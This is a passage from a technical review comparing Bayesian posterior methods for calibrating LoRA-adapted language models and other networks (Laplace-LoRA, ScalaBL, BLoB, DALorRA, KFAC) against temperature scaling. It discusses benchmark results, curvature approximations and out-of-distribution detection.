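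Lin and colleagues also tested larger models on mathematics problems. For Qwen2.5-14B, the calibration error over the reasoning text was 12.2% after ordinary fine-tuning, 7.1% with Laplace-LoRA and 5.8% with their method. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, the corresponding errors were 9.0%, 7.1% and 6.3%. The gain was much smaller for predicting text from Wikipedia articles, where the model was already well calibrated and the error fell from 1.48% to 1.41%.

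### Eight random numbers per layer

Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, reduce the learned distribution much further. Their method, ScalaBL, puts a vector $s$ of $r$ random numbers between the two adapter matrices:

$$W=W_0+U\,\text{diag}(s)\,D.$$

Training fits a mean and a variance for each entry of $s$, and point estimates for $U$ and $D$. At rank 8, the means and variances add 16 numbers per adapted layer, or about 1,000 for a whole model. BLoB, an earlier variational method from 2024, fits a separate variance for every entry of $D$, so it adds millions.

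The small number of random variables limits how the draws can vary. The adapter update is a sum of $r$ rank-one matrices, $\sum_i s_iu_id_i^\top$, where $u_i$ is a column of $U$ and $d_i^\top$ is a row of $D$. A draw can strengthen, weaken or reverse each term but cannot change the directions $u_i$ and $d_i$, so the spread of the draws does not show whether fine-tuning found the wrong directions.

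The number of extra variables ScalaBL adds per layer does not depend on the width of the model. Samplawski and colleagues used this to fine-tune a model with 32 billion weights, compared with 7 billion in the work on Laplace-LoRA and BLoB. They report that ScalaBL is competitive with or better than both methods, on familiar questions and under distribution shift.

### Searching for a single width

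*Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2025) starts from a finished adapter and searches for the widest posterior that keeps the drop in performance within a chosen tolerance, without computing curvature or training a distribution. The shape of the posterior is fixed in advance, so the search only has to find one number, $\sigma$. It raises $\sigma$ until performance on a small set of examples falls by more than the tolerance.

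The shape is isotropic within a low-rank space. Let the columns of $Q$ be an orthonormal basis for the outputs that the adapter can reach. A draw adds $\sigma QE$ to the weight matrix, where $E$ has independent standard normal entries, so the covariance of the update is

$$\sigma^2\,I\otimes QQ^\top.$$

This posterior's covariance is a single Kronecker product, but the data determine only its scale, so the posterior is equally wide for inputs that were common in fine-tuning and inputs that never occurred. It treats $W_0$ as deterministic and has no variation in output directions that the adapter cannot change.

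The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the search is equivalent to a form of variational inference. It reports better uncertainty estimates than earlier methods. If a single well-chosen width can compete with a posterior that uses curvature, much of the benefit may come from setting the overall amount of noise correctly.

### One product or several

None of these methods keeps a sum of several Kronecker products as its estimate of the curvature. Yang and colleagues write the Fisher matrix of an adapter as a sum over examples, but their method stores a single pair of factors. The posteriors over cores, experts and untrained adapters also have one product per matrix plus the prior. ScalaBL does produce a sum when one writes out the covariance of the full update,

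$$\sum_{i=1}^r\sigma_i^2\;d_id_i^\top\otimes u_iu_i^\top,$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of $s_i$. These $r$ products follow from the choice of random variables, though, and do not approximate a Fisher matrix.

For adapters, the exact Fisher matrix of $U$ or $D$ can be written as a sum of at most 64 Kronecker products, because one factor in each product is an 8 by 8 matrix with 64 entries. If each token counts as a separate example, these small factors are symmetric and 36 products are enough. The large factors would still need compression, and the sum would be harder to invert. An 8 by 8 core does not need Kronecker products, because its full Fisher matrix has only 4,096 entries.

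## How well the estimates track errors and unfamiliar inputs

In 2021, most practitioners who wanted uncertainty estimates from a neural network trained several copies (a deep ensemble) or left dropout on at test time. Daxberger and colleagues compared the Laplace approximation with these more popular methods and concluded that it was competitive and needed much less computation. They attributed its unpopularity to a belief that it was computationally demanding, hard to implement and inferior.

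That verdict covers a family of methods, because the user chooses which weights get a distribution, how to structure the curvature matrix and how to set the prior precision. Daxberger and colleagues mention that some earlier work tuned the prior using OOD data. This makes an OOD test easier than real use, where nobody knows what the unfamiliar inputs will look like. The comparison also predates Laplace posteriors for LoRA adapters, so language models need to be tested separately.

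### One fitted temperature against a whole posterior

Fine-tuning barely improves accuracy on many of the question sets from the previous section. For example, Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model, answers 91.2% of the ARC-Challenge questions correctly before fine-tuning and 91.8% afterwards. In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) argue that on such data a Bayesian adapter is mostly a computationally demanding way to calibrate the model's confidence in what it already knew. Their benchmark adds tasks with more to learn, such as choosing the formula for a plotted curve, where fine-tuning raises accuracy from 67% to 97%. It also adds yes-or-no questions about radiology images (SLAKE) and mathematics problems with diagrams (MathVerse).

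Every method used adapters of rank 8, and those that required sampling used ten samples. Results are averaged over four training runs. The baselines include temperature scaling. The table gives calibration error (in per cent) and NLL. The first two columns are for Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on OpenBookQA. The MMLU column averages five subjects that this fine-tuning did not cover. The last two columns are for Qwen3-VL-8B, which also accepts images, fine-tuned on each task.

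| Method | OpenBookQA | MMLU subjects | SLAKE | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 5.6 / 0.35 | 21.8 / 1.24 | 10.0 / 0.98 | 43.9 / 4.76 |
| Temperature scaling | 3.3 / 0.22 | 12.6 / 0.77 | 3.2 / 0.27 | 9.7 / 1.14 |
| Ensemble of ten adapters | 5.7 / 0.29 | 19.2 / 1.08 | 8.2 / 0.72 | 22.2 / 1.85 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 7.1 / 0.25 | 11.4 / 0.81 | 10.9 / 0.32 | 6.9 / 1.11 |
| BLoB | 3.3 / 0.22 | 14.9 / 0.89 | 4.9 / 0.28 | 17.1 / 1.22 |
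| ScalaBL | 2.6 / 0.21 | 14.1 / 0.80 | 3.7 / 0.27 | 15.3 / 1.07 |
| Search for a single width | 4.1 / 0.27 | 16.8 / 0.99 | 8.1 / 0.58 | 36.4 / 3.18 |

Temperature scaling does about as well as the best posteriors in every column. The MMLU results are the most surprising, because distribution shift is a common reason for wanting a posterior. The temperature came from held-out OpenBookQA questions, yet it gave the lowest NLL in four of the five new subjects, with ScalaBL better in biology. On MathVerse, ScalaBL has a slightly lower NLL than temperature scaling, but it also answers more questions correctly (58% against 51%), so the lower NLL may not reflect better calibration.

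Temperature scaling needs labelled examples that the model has not trained on. For SLAKE, it used 355 of these alongside 1,681 training examples. The posteriors did not use the held-out examples. Samplawski and colleagues themselves recommend temperature scaling to anyone who mainly wants a calibrated classifier and can collect a validation set.

### Too little confidence

On ARC-Challenge with Qwen3-8B, Laplace-LoRA has a calibration error of 43%, against 8% for the ordinary adapter. Laplace-LoRA's accuracy is 88%, so it could be overconfident by at most 12 points on average. Most of the error must therefore be underconfidence, with an average confidence near 45%. On ARC-Easy, its calibration error grows with model size, from 5% for the smallest model (0.6 billion weights) to 41% for the largest (14 billion).

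A likely explanation is that confidently classified examples add little curvature, and so little precision, and larger models classify more examples confidently. The posterior over the adapter weights then stays almost as wide as the prior, and larger models also have more adapter weights to vary. Samplawski and colleagues copied each method's settings from its original code, so choosing a prior precision for these models might remove much of the problem.

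An underconfident model can look robust because its low confidence matches its accuracy better when the questions get harder. Samplawski and colleagues trained the smallest Qwen3 model to evaluate logical formulas, then gave it the same kind of problem drawn as circuits. The ordinary adapter's accuracy fell from 85% to 63%, and its calibration error rose from 3% to 13%. With the single-width posterior, accuracy fell from 83% to 60%, but calibration error also fell, from 7% to 3%. Calibration improved because the model's low confidence suited the harder test, not because the model had become better at recognising its limits.

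### The size of the training set

Winogrande, a set of sentences in which the model must choose between two ways to fill a gap, comes with training sets of several sizes. This table gives the NLL of Qwen3-8B on the same test questions after training on each. For reference, the last row gives the NLL of a model whose confidence in every answer equals the ordinary adapter's accuracy.

| Method | 160 examples | 640 | 2,558 | 10,234 |
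|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 3.03 | 2.61 | 1.42 | 0.36 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| BLoB | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| ScalaBL | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Constant confidence | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.41 |

The posteriors improve most on ordinary fine-tuning when the training set is small. But with 160 or 640 examples, every method has a worse NLL than constant confidence. At these sizes, the posteriors correct a severe failure of ordinary fine-tuning, but their probabilities don't help with individual questions. With 2,558 examples, all three posteriors beat constant confidence, but temperature scaling does not. With 10,234, the ordinary adapter also beats it, and the posteriors have little left to improve.

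The temperature in this test was fitted on 30,164 held-out examples. Someone with that many labels would normally train on more than 160 of them, so the comparison favours temperature scaling at the small training sizes. Surprisingly, temperature scaling still left a calibration error of about 13% at those sizes, and Samplawski and colleagues do not explain why.

### Small and large shifts on Llama 3.1

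Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, compared about ten methods on Llama 3.1-8B. Their own, DALorRA, writes the adapted weights as

$$W=W_0+U\,\text{diag}(z)\,D,$$

where each entry of $z$ is zero or one. ScalaBL has Gaussian numbers in the same place. Training learns the probability that each of the eight entries is one, which adds 520 numbers for the whole model, and prediction averages over ten random masks.

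Every model was fine-tuned on OpenBookQA, then tested on ARC questions, a small shift from the training data, and on college chemistry and physics questions, which are large shifts. The table gives calibration error (in per cent) and negative log-likelihood (NLL). SoRA, one of the baselines, learns which parts of an adapter to switch off but has no distribution over weights.

| Method | OpenBookQA | ARC-Challenge | Chemistry | Physics |
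|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 9.8 / 0.61 | 14.5 / 1.07 | 32.5 / 1.91 | 38.4 / 2.25 |
| Ensemble | 8.2 / 0.45 | 11.4 / 0.72 | 18.9 / 1.40 | 26.8 / 1.50 |
| SoRA | 8.7 / 0.82 | 7.4 / 0.79 | 13.9 / 1.16 | 16.2 / 1.31 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 8.9 / 0.94 | 7.8 / 1.17 | 14.5 / 1.27 | 13.2 / 1.28 |
| BLoB | 3.4 / 0.38 | 7.0 / 0.61 | 14.8 / 1.23 | 12.3 / 1.28 |
| Search for a single width | 4.5 / 0.36 | 7.1 / 0.60 | 15.3 / 1.34 | 16.3 / 1.26 |
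| DALorRA | 3.1 / 0.36 | 6.2 / 0.54 | 14.6 / 1.25 | 15.5 / 1.25 |

On familiar questions and under the small shift, DALorRA, BLoB and the single-width search are clearly better than ordinary fine-tuning and the ensemble. Under the large shifts, all the posteriors still have less than half the ordinary adapter's calibration error. In chemistry, however, SoRA, a single network, has the best value on both measures.

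The differences among the better methods in chemistry and physics mean little, because each test has only about a hundred questions. With ten questions in a confidence group, chance alone produces large gaps between confidence and accuracy. The number of heads in ten fair coin tosses differs from five by 1.2 on average, so even a perfectly calibrated prediction of 50% would have an average gap of 12 percentage points. Values between 12% and 16% are therefore close to the best that can be expected from tests this small. The same applies to the MMLU subjects in the benchmark above, so the NLL is the better guide in both cases.

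Under the large shifts, the posteriors' NLL is about what a model with the same confidence on every question would get. Their accuracy there is between 43% and 50%. A model with that accuracy would have an NLL between 1.24 and 1.31 if it always gave its preferred answer a probability equal to its accuracy and split the rest evenly among the other three answers. The posteriors score between 1.23 and 1.34, so miscalibration roughly cancels any benefit they get from being more confident on some questions than on others.

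Another problem is that at least one of the Laplace-LoRA row's numbers for ARC-Easy is probably wrong. When trained on that set, Laplace-LoRA has an accuracy of 91%, a calibration error of 5% and an NLL of 1.04. For all three to hold, the model would have to give the correct answer a probability of about one in 27,000 on a typical mistake. That is unlikely, because the ordinary adapter has an NLL of 0.46 on the same questions and a Laplace posterior normally softens extreme probabilities.

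Zhang and colleagues did not include temperature scaling, which would have been the most informative baseline. As a control, they replaced the random masks with their learned averages, which makes DALorRA a single deterministic network. Its uncertainty estimates remained competitive. Much of the benefit may therefore come from training with random masks, which discourages overfitting, rather than from averaging over a posterior when predicting.

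### Which answers to distrust

Neither comparison reports an AUROC for errors on its multiple-choice tasks, but the NLL on SLAKE is indirect evidence. Each question there has only two possible answers, so temperature scaling cannot change how predictions rank by confidence. A posterior that ranked mistakes much better should therefore have a clearly lower NLL at similar accuracy. The best posterior had an NLL of 0.265, against 0.270 for temperature scaling, a difference smaller than the spread of about 0.008 between runs.

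Samplawski and colleagues also added noise to the SLAKE images and, at the highest noise level, measured the average entropy of the wrong predictions. Ordinary adapters had low entropy on their mistakes, while the Bayesian methods and temperature scaling had much higher entropy. But this average covers only mistakes, so a model with high entropy on every prediction would also score well. A ranking test would also have to check that the right answers had lower entropy.

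The posteriors get their best result in this benchmark on active learning, where the model chooses the examples it will learn from. On the task of matching formulas to curves, each model started with ten labelled examples and repeatedly added the ten it scored highest out of a random thousand. The Bayesian methods scored examples by mutual information, and the others used entropy. All the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA reached a lower NLL than the single-network baselines, and ScalaBL did especially well. But Samplawski and colleagues suspect that ScalaBL benefits from being hard to overfit on a few examples. Training every method on the same randomly chosen examples could separate this effect from the benefit of choosing better examples.

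Zhang, Ren and colleagues test ranking directly on TriviaQA, where the model writes a short answer instead of choosing one. They generated answers with several draws from each posterior and used the share that matched exactly as the confidence. The AUROC was 0.821 for DALorRA, 0.819 for BLoB, 0.807 for the single-width search and 0.784 for C-LoRA, whose uncertainty depends on the input. These results show that agreement between answers is a good signal, but not that one needs a posterior to get it. An ordinary model also gives varying answers if one samples its words at random, and the test doesn't include that baseline.

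### Boxes around cars

Outside classification, a prediction can be wrong by a small or large amount. In *Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) fitted a KFAC posterior to CenterPoint, which detects objects around a vehicle. CenterPoint gives each detected object a box described by nine numbers: three for position, three for size, one for direction and two for velocity. They aimed to estimate a separate uncertainty for each box without changing the detector's output, which manufacturers may already have tested for safety.

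Linearised prediction keeps the original output as its mean, so it suits this purpose. But computing the variances exactly takes one backward pass for each number, or 450 for a scene with 50 boxes. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues instead draw $k$ random directions $\eta_i$ from the posterior, take a tiny step along each and measure the change:

$$\frac{f(x,\theta^*+\varepsilon\eta_i)-f(x,\theta^*)}{\varepsilon}\approx J(x)\,\eta_i .$$

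The covariance of these $k$ vectors estimates $J\Sigma J^\top$ for all boxes at once. Because $\varepsilon$ is small, the perturbed weights stay close to the trained weights and avoid the distant values that make ordinary samples from a Laplace posterior predict poorly.

They tested the method on driving scenes from nuScenes by comparing the uncertainties with the detector's accuracy, and they report good quality, but the design limits what this test can show. The covariance contains only uncertainty about the weights, so intervals built from it leave out noise in the sensor data and are likely to contain the true box too rarely. Their derivation also averages the Fisher matrix over the training examples instead of summing it. Taken literally, this makes every variance too large by a factor equal to the number of training examples, so the overall scale needs separate calibration. This factor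 does not change how the boxes rank by uncertainty, but to get a single score per box, they add the variances of all nine numbers, which mixes squared metres with squared radians. An object that the detector misses gets no box and therefore no uncertainty.

### Why doubt should grow far from the data

The usual argument for using a posterior on unfamiliar inputs relies on a theorem by Kristiadi and colleagues, which shows that a Gaussian posterior limits a ReLU network's confidence however far the input is scaled up. The theorem assumes two classes, a covariance matrix with all positive eigenvalues, and MacKay's correction.

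A posterior over the last layer is enough, and in that case the reason is simple. Let $\phi$ be the last layer's input, $\mu$ the mean of its weights, $\Sigma$ their covariance and $s$ the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$. The corrected logit then satisfies

$$\frac{|\mu^\top\phi|}{\sqrt{1+\pi\,\phi^\top\Sigma\,\phi/8}}\;\le\;\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert\,\lVert\phi\rVert}{\sqrt{1+\pi s\lVert\phi\rVert^2/8}}\;<\;\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sqrt{\pi s/8}}.$$

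The right-hand side does not depend on the input, so no input can push the confidence all the way to one.

This bound can still be very close to one. If $\lVert\mu\rVert=5$ and $s=1$, it allows a logit of 8, or a confidence of 0.9997. The eigenvalue $s$ corresponds to the direction that the data constrain most tightly, and it shrinks as the training set grows. At $s=0.01$, the bound allows a logit of 80, or a confidence of almost exactly one. The actual confidence may be much lower, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

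Realistic OOD inputs are also not far away in the theorem's sense. A photograph of a house number has pixel values in the same range as a photograph of a dog. Text in an unknown language uses the same token vocabulary as any other text, and transformers rescale the activations between layers, which keeps them from growing without limit.

An unfamiliar input may look more certain than a familiar one. Suppose two last-layer weights each have variance 0.25 and are uncorrelated. A familiar picture with features $(3,2)$ gives the logit a variance of 3.25. An unfamiliar picture that barely activates the layer, with features $(0.2,0.1)$, gives it a variance of 0.0125. The logit will also be small, so the total entropy is high, as it should be. But the epistemic part is almost zero, so a detector based on that part alone would rank the picture as very familiar. The term $a^\top A^{-1}a$ in a KFAC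 posterior also shrinks when the activations are small. This may be one reason total entropy detected unfamiliar text better than its epistemic part did in the RoBERTa experiments of the previous section.

Networks from different training runs may also make similar predictions on the training data but different ones elsewhere, and a Gaussian around one of these networks captures little of that variation.

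### Scientific statements in Samoan

A test on Llama 3 shows how well epistemic uncertainty can work and how much it depends on the posterior. In *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors*, Duffield, Donatella and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the 218 million weights in the last attention layer of the 8-billion-weight model on science textbooks. They trained ten copies in parallel with stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which adds noise to training so that it samples weights from the posterior. They then had the models predict the last word of 100 scientific statements in English and of the same statements in Samoan, which served as out-of-distribution inputs.

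| Model and score | AUROC for Samoan |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 without fine-tuning, entropy | 0.62 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, entropy | 0.80 |
| Ten sampled networks, total entropy | 0.90 |
| Ten sampled networks, epistemic part | 0.95 |

With 100 statements in each language, each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.02 to 0.04, so the gain from 0.80 to 0.95 is probably real. Unlike in the RoBERTa experiments, the epistemic part does better than the total, because it excludes the entropy that arises when an English sentence can end in several sensible ways. Many of the sentences can, and this entropy doesn't reflect a lack of knowledge. The sampled networks predicted the English words slightly worse than the ordinary network, with a loss of 4.4 against 4.2.

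Detecting Samoan is an easy test, since a simple language detector would do it almost perfectly. A harder test would use English statements from a field unfamiliar to the model. A natural baseline would be an ensemble of ten ordinary fine-tuning runs without the added noise. Duffield and colleagues note that the noise becomes very small with large datasets, so this ensemble might have done just as well.

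They also tried collecting all the samples from one long training run. This gave no better epistemic uncertainty than a single network, which they attribute to the run staying near one peak of the posterior. A Laplace approximation also covers only one peak, so a Kronecker-structured posterior around a single set of weights might also fail to improve epistemic uncertainty. The AUROC of 0.95 is therefore not evidence for such a posterior.

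In a separate experiment on film reviews, Duffield and colleagues found that Gaussian posteriors needed temperatures well below one to predict well, while sampled posteriors showed only a mild cold posterior effect. All the Gaussians had diagonal covariances, and Kronecker-factored ones might have done better. Still, the result suggests that the shape of the approximate posterior, rather than Bayes' rule itself, causes much of the cold posterior effect.

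### Adapter uncertainty that does not shrink

Epistemic uncertainty should fall as a model sees more data. *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Rosso, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) measured how fast it falls by training networks on increasingly large subsets of a dataset. Across image classifiers, ensembles, dropout and sampling methods, uncertainty usually followed a power law in dataset size, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes. The slope varied with the method and the optimiser. With one optimiser designed to find flat regions of the loss, epistemic uncertainty rose as the dataset grew.

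Rosso and colleagues tested Laplace-LoRA by fine-tuning Phi-2, a small language model from Microsoft, on pairs of possibly duplicate questions and on ARC. The uncertainty stayed flat regardless of how much fine-tuning data they used. They suggest that the huge amount of pre-training data had already saturated the uncertainty, so the comparatively tiny fine-tuning datasets could not change it.

Pre-training data do not enter a Laplace-LoRA posterior, so this explanation can only work indirectly. Pre-training can make the model confident about the fine-tuning examples from the start, so that they add little curvature.

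In that case, the flat line would mean that the prior dominates. With a prior precision of 1 and a direction in which each example adds 0.00001 to the precision, the variance is 0.99 after 1,000 examples and still 0.91 after 10,000. If each example added 0.1 instead, the variance would fall from 0.0099 to 0.0010. Rosso and colleagues confirm that the variance of a linearised Laplace posterior eventually shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, so a flat line suggests that the prior still outweighed the data. Compressing the Kronecker factors would add to this effect. Refitting the prior precision for each dataset size could also hide a decline in variance.

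If the uncertainty is flat and close to zero, the draws hardly differ and the posterior is of little use. If it is flat and large, it mostly reflects the prior. Comparing the variance of the predictions under the posterior with their variance under the prior alone could distinguish the two cases. In either case, a user could not tell from the uncertainty whether the model had seen 500 relevant examples or 50,000.

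### Short answers and long ones

Nearly all these language-model tests score one token, such as the letter of an answer or the word "yes". This simplifies the mathematics because the network then acts as an ordinary classifier with a few classes. But people mostly use language models for longer texts, and Zhang and colleagues name open-ended generation as a gap in their evaluation.

The TriviaQA method does not extend to long answers, because two correct paragraphs will almost never match word for word. Adding up the uncertainty of all the tokens mixes doubt about facts with freedom of wording, because a sentence can begin in many equally good ways and its first words have high entropy even if the model is sure of the facts. Epistemic uncertainty should be good for separating the two, so the lack of tests on long answers is a serious omission.

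The multimodal benchmark and the Llama 3.1 comparison also omit baselines that use only a model's output, for example by asking the model for its confidence or checking whether repeated answers agree. These methods need neither a posterior nor access to the weights, and Samplawski and colleagues describe them as the most popular approaches to uncertainty in large models.

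## Whether a closer fit to the curvature gives better uncertainty

Lee and colleagues reduced the error of their curvature matrices on ImageNet and got no better uncertainty for it. On language models, a single fitted temperature did about as well as the best posteriors. Such results are puzzling if a better matrix means better uncertainty, but that conclusion depends on four premises:

1. Richer structure brings the matrix closer to the true curvature.
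2. A more accurate curvature matrix brings the Gaussian closer to the true posterior.
3. A Gaussian closer to the posterior gives better calibrated predictions.
4. It also separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones more reliably.

Any one of them can fail while the others hold.

### Closer to the curvature

Within a single layer, correcting KFAC's eigenvalues never increases the Frobenius error, and the power method finds the single Kronecker product that minimises it.

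Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, tested whether such improvements have practical worth. Their task was to compute influence functions, which estimate how a network's output would change if one training example were missing, without retraining the network. The estimate is proportional to

$$\nabla_\theta m^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\ell_n,$$

where $m$ is the output of interest and $\ell_n$ the loss on the training example. The variance of a linearised prediction, $g^\top\Sigma g$ with $g$ the gradient of the output, has nearly the same form. Both put an inverse curvature matrix between two gradients, so results for one are at least suggestive for the other.

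The experiments used small fully connected networks trained on 1,797 tiny images of handwritten digits. The true effects were measured by retraining about 5,000 times per setting with half of the data left out. Across five matrices, from the exact Hessian to plain KFAC, more accurate matrices generally gave better influence scores, with the Hessian best and KFAC worst. The step from eigenvalue-corrected to plain KFAC accounted for 35% to 70% of the total error, which is a good reason to correct the eigenvalues before trying anything more elaborate.

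However, the size of a matrix error was a poor predictor of how much it reduced influence quality. For a network of depth eight, the table lists the four simplifications that turn the Hessian into KFAC, with each one's share of the matrix error and of the loss in influence quality.

| Simplification | Error, 10 epochs | Quality loss, 10 epochs | Error, 1,000 epochs | Quality loss, 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
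| Gauss-Newton instead of Hessian | 4% | 72% | 0% | 5% |
| No correlations between layers | 7% | 13% | 8% | 47% |
| Kronecker-factored eigenvectors | 30% | −2% | 51% | 9% |
| KFAC's eigenvalues | 60% | 18% | 41% | 39% |

The columns for 1,000 epochs matter more because a Laplace approximation is computed at the end of training. In those columns, ignoring correlations between layers causes 8% of the error and almost half of the damage. Adding more Kronecker products per layer cannot fix this. The differences between the matrices also shrank as the networks converged.

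The main obstacle to applying these results to Laplace posteriors is the prior. Hong and colleagues left it out and ignored every eigenvalue smaller than 0.0001 in magnitude, so the inverse is zero in those directions. A Laplace posterior gives those directions the largest variance, $1/\tau$. A prior also reduces the effect of errors in small eigenvalues. If the true curvature in some direction is 0.01 and the approximation gives 0.001, the variance is 1,000 instead of 100 without a prior, but 0.999 instead of 0.990 with a prior precision of 1. A posterior should therefore benefit less from accurate small eigenvalues than an influence function does. Hong and colleagues also warn that their results may not transfer to larger networks, and they tested no convolutional networks or transformers.

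An approximation that fits each layer's curvature more closely can still give a worse covariance for the predictions. Fifen, Karambal and Hennig (2026), in *Stochastic Lanczos Quadrature for Computational Uncertainty in Linear Algebra*, compared several approximations with the exact Laplace posterior, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two Gaussians over the logits, averaged over test images. On Fashion-MNIST, with a network of 11,878 weights, the divergence was 0.98 for KFAC and 5.25 for the diagonal posterior. With ten logits, doubling every variance would give the first value, and making every variance about three times too small would give the second. On CIFAR-10, with 673,000 weights, the diagonal posterior was closer than KFAC, with a divergence of 0.36 against 0.39. Both overestimated the total variance of the predictions there, KFAC by 59% and the diagonal by 47%.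 Ignoring correlations between layers can cause such an overestimate.

The divergence they used is also much larger for posteriors that are too narrow than for ones that are too wide. For a single logit, it is 3.3 when the variance is ten times too small and only 0.7 when it is ten times too large. On Fashion-MNIST, KFAC's total variance was 44% too large and the diagonal's was 19% too small, so part of KFAC's apparent advantage may come from overestimating the variance rather than underestimating it.

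### From the curvature to the posterior

Even the exact curvature describes the posterior only near the trained weights. The classical theory of the Laplace approximation assumes an isolated peak with curvature in every direction. Pal and Rai (2026) point out in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* that ReLU networks violate this assumption. Multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged, so the likelihood has long curved ridges instead of isolated peaks. A prior adds enough curvature to define a Gaussian, but the classical argument for trusting that Gaussian no longer applies.

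The two-weight network $f(x)=w_1\max(0,w_2x)$ shows how this affects a more accurate matrix. As before, the trained weights are $(1,1)$, the squared inputs sum to 100, the noise has unit variance and the prior precision is 1. The data determine the product $w_1w_2$, so the true posterior follows a curve. The exact Gauss-Newton matrix gives a standard deviation of 1 along the line tangent to this curve at $(1,1)$. Moving one standard deviation along the line changes the weights to about $(1.71, 0.29)$ and reduces their product to 0.5. The Gaussian density there is 61% of its peak, but the true posterior density is hundreds of thousands of times lower than its peak. KFAC ignores the correlation between the weights and gives a standard deviation of only 0.1 in the same direction. Moving by that amount changes the product by half a per cent, so the weights stay where the true posterior density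 is high.

Neither Gaussian fits the valley well. The KFAC Gaussian misses nearly all of its length, and the Gaussian from the exact matrix leaves it immediately. But when one samples weights and runs the network without linearising it, the less accurate matrix does less harm. This may be why sampling with only the diagonal sometimes beat linearised prediction in the small regression test by Weber and colleagues.

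Linearised prediction avoids the problem by approximating the posterior of the linearised network instead of that of the original network. A more accurate curvature matrix then does bring the approximation closer to that linearised posterior.

A covariance matrix describes the posterior around one peak, so even an accurate one can't represent the other peaks. If most of the useful disagreement is between peaks, as the experiment with Samoan statements suggests, a richer covariance structure around one peak will still miss most of it.

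Wenzel and colleagues found the cold posterior effect without assuming a Gaussian posterior, so it raises a different doubt. If a network's true posterior predicts badly, approximating it more closely does not improve the predictions.

How serious this is depends on what causes the effect. If curated labels or data augmentation cause it, the likelihood is wrong, and even an exact covariance would describe the wrong distribution. If the approximation causes it, as the experiments of Duffield and colleagues suggest, then a better covariance structure should move the best temperature towards one. Wenzel and colleagues suspected the prior. When they drew the weights of an image classifier from a standard normal prior, each draw assigned most training images to the same few classes. A bad prior should do more harm with the exact Gauss-Newton matrix than with KFAC, because only the exact matrix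 keeps the full width of the prior in directions that the data do not constrain.

### Calibration

Fifen and colleagues also measured how well the posteriors predict, so their Fashion-MNIST experiment tests fairly directly whether a closer posterior gives better calibration. Every posterior used the same trained network and prior precision. Their method uses the Lanczos algorithm, which needs only products of the curvature matrix with vectors and assumes no Kronecker structure. After $s$ steps, it describes the matrix on a subspace of $s$ dimensions. Stopping there would leave zero variance in all other directions, although the posterior is widest in many of them. They therefore estimate the total missing variance and spread nearly all of it evenly over the other directions.

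| Posterior | KL divergence from exact | Calibration error | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (trained weights only) | – | 2.8% | 0.2613 |
| Diagonal | 5.25 | 1.5% | 0.2536 |
| KFAC | 0.98 | 2.6% | 0.2604 |
| Low-rank plus constant variance | 4.55 | 11.4% | 0.3509 |
| Lanczos, 230 dimensions | 0.55 | 1.9% | 0.2520 |
| Lanczos, 1,000 dimensions | 0.016 | 1.7% | 0.2499 |
| Exact Laplace | 0 | 1.5% | 0.2498 |

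The diagonal posterior approximates the exact posterior poorly but is equally well calibrated. The low-rank posterior in the fourth row is about as far from the exact posterior as the diagonal is, but its calibration error is more than seven times as large. Distance from the exact posterior is therefore a poor predictor of calibration. One reason is that the KL divergence includes errors in the correlations between logits and in the variances of single inputs, while calibration error averages over large groups of predictions, where such errors can cancel.

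The NLL results give more support to the idea that a more accurate posterior helps. The NLL improved steadily as the Lanczos approximation gained dimensions, and it was best with the exact posterior. But the exact posterior improved it by just 0.0115 over having no posterior. The diagonal achieved two thirds of that improvement and KFAC less than a tenth, even though KFAC is much closer to the exact posterior. On CIFAR-10, the Lanczos posterior with 500 dimensions was practically identical to the exact one and had the best NLL (0.357, against 0.368 for the diagonal and 0.372 for KFAC), with standard errors of about 0.015.

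Fifen and colleagues computed the "exact" curvature in this experiment from only 200 training images and scaled it up to the full dataset. With ten classes, such a matrix has at most 2,000 non-zero eigenvalues, so the reference posterior is just the prior in most of the 11,878 directions on Fashion-MNIST. They also used this curvature to choose the prior precision, which may not suit KFAC. KFAC's predictions were too uncertain at that setting, and a stronger prior might have improved them.

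A study of text embeddings gives similar but weaker evidence. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors. In *Uncertainty-Driven Embedding Convolution*, Lim, Noh and colleagues (2025) put a Laplace posterior on the last layer of such a model and tested its calibration on a two-class task made from search queries. The posterior reduced the calibration error from 0.063 to 0.036. Extending it from one layer to as many as six left the error between 0.035 and 0.038.

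The extra layers probably had diagonal covariances, since the one-layer figure matches the diagonal result. If so, the test made more weights uncertain but did not model the correlations between them. When Lim and colleagues replaced the diagonal with KFAC on a single layer, the error fell by 0.008 to 0.028. That drop is almost a third of the diagonal posterior's improvement over no posterior, and larger than any difference between numbers of layers, though they call the two results nearly identical. Without repeated runs, it could also be due to chance.

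The finding about layers does not hold for every model. For LLaMA2-7B, Yang and colleagues found that a posterior over all adapters reduced calibration error far more than one over the output layer alone. Fine-tuning had made that model badly overconfident, so it had much more calibration error to correct than the embedding model.

### Unfamiliar inputs

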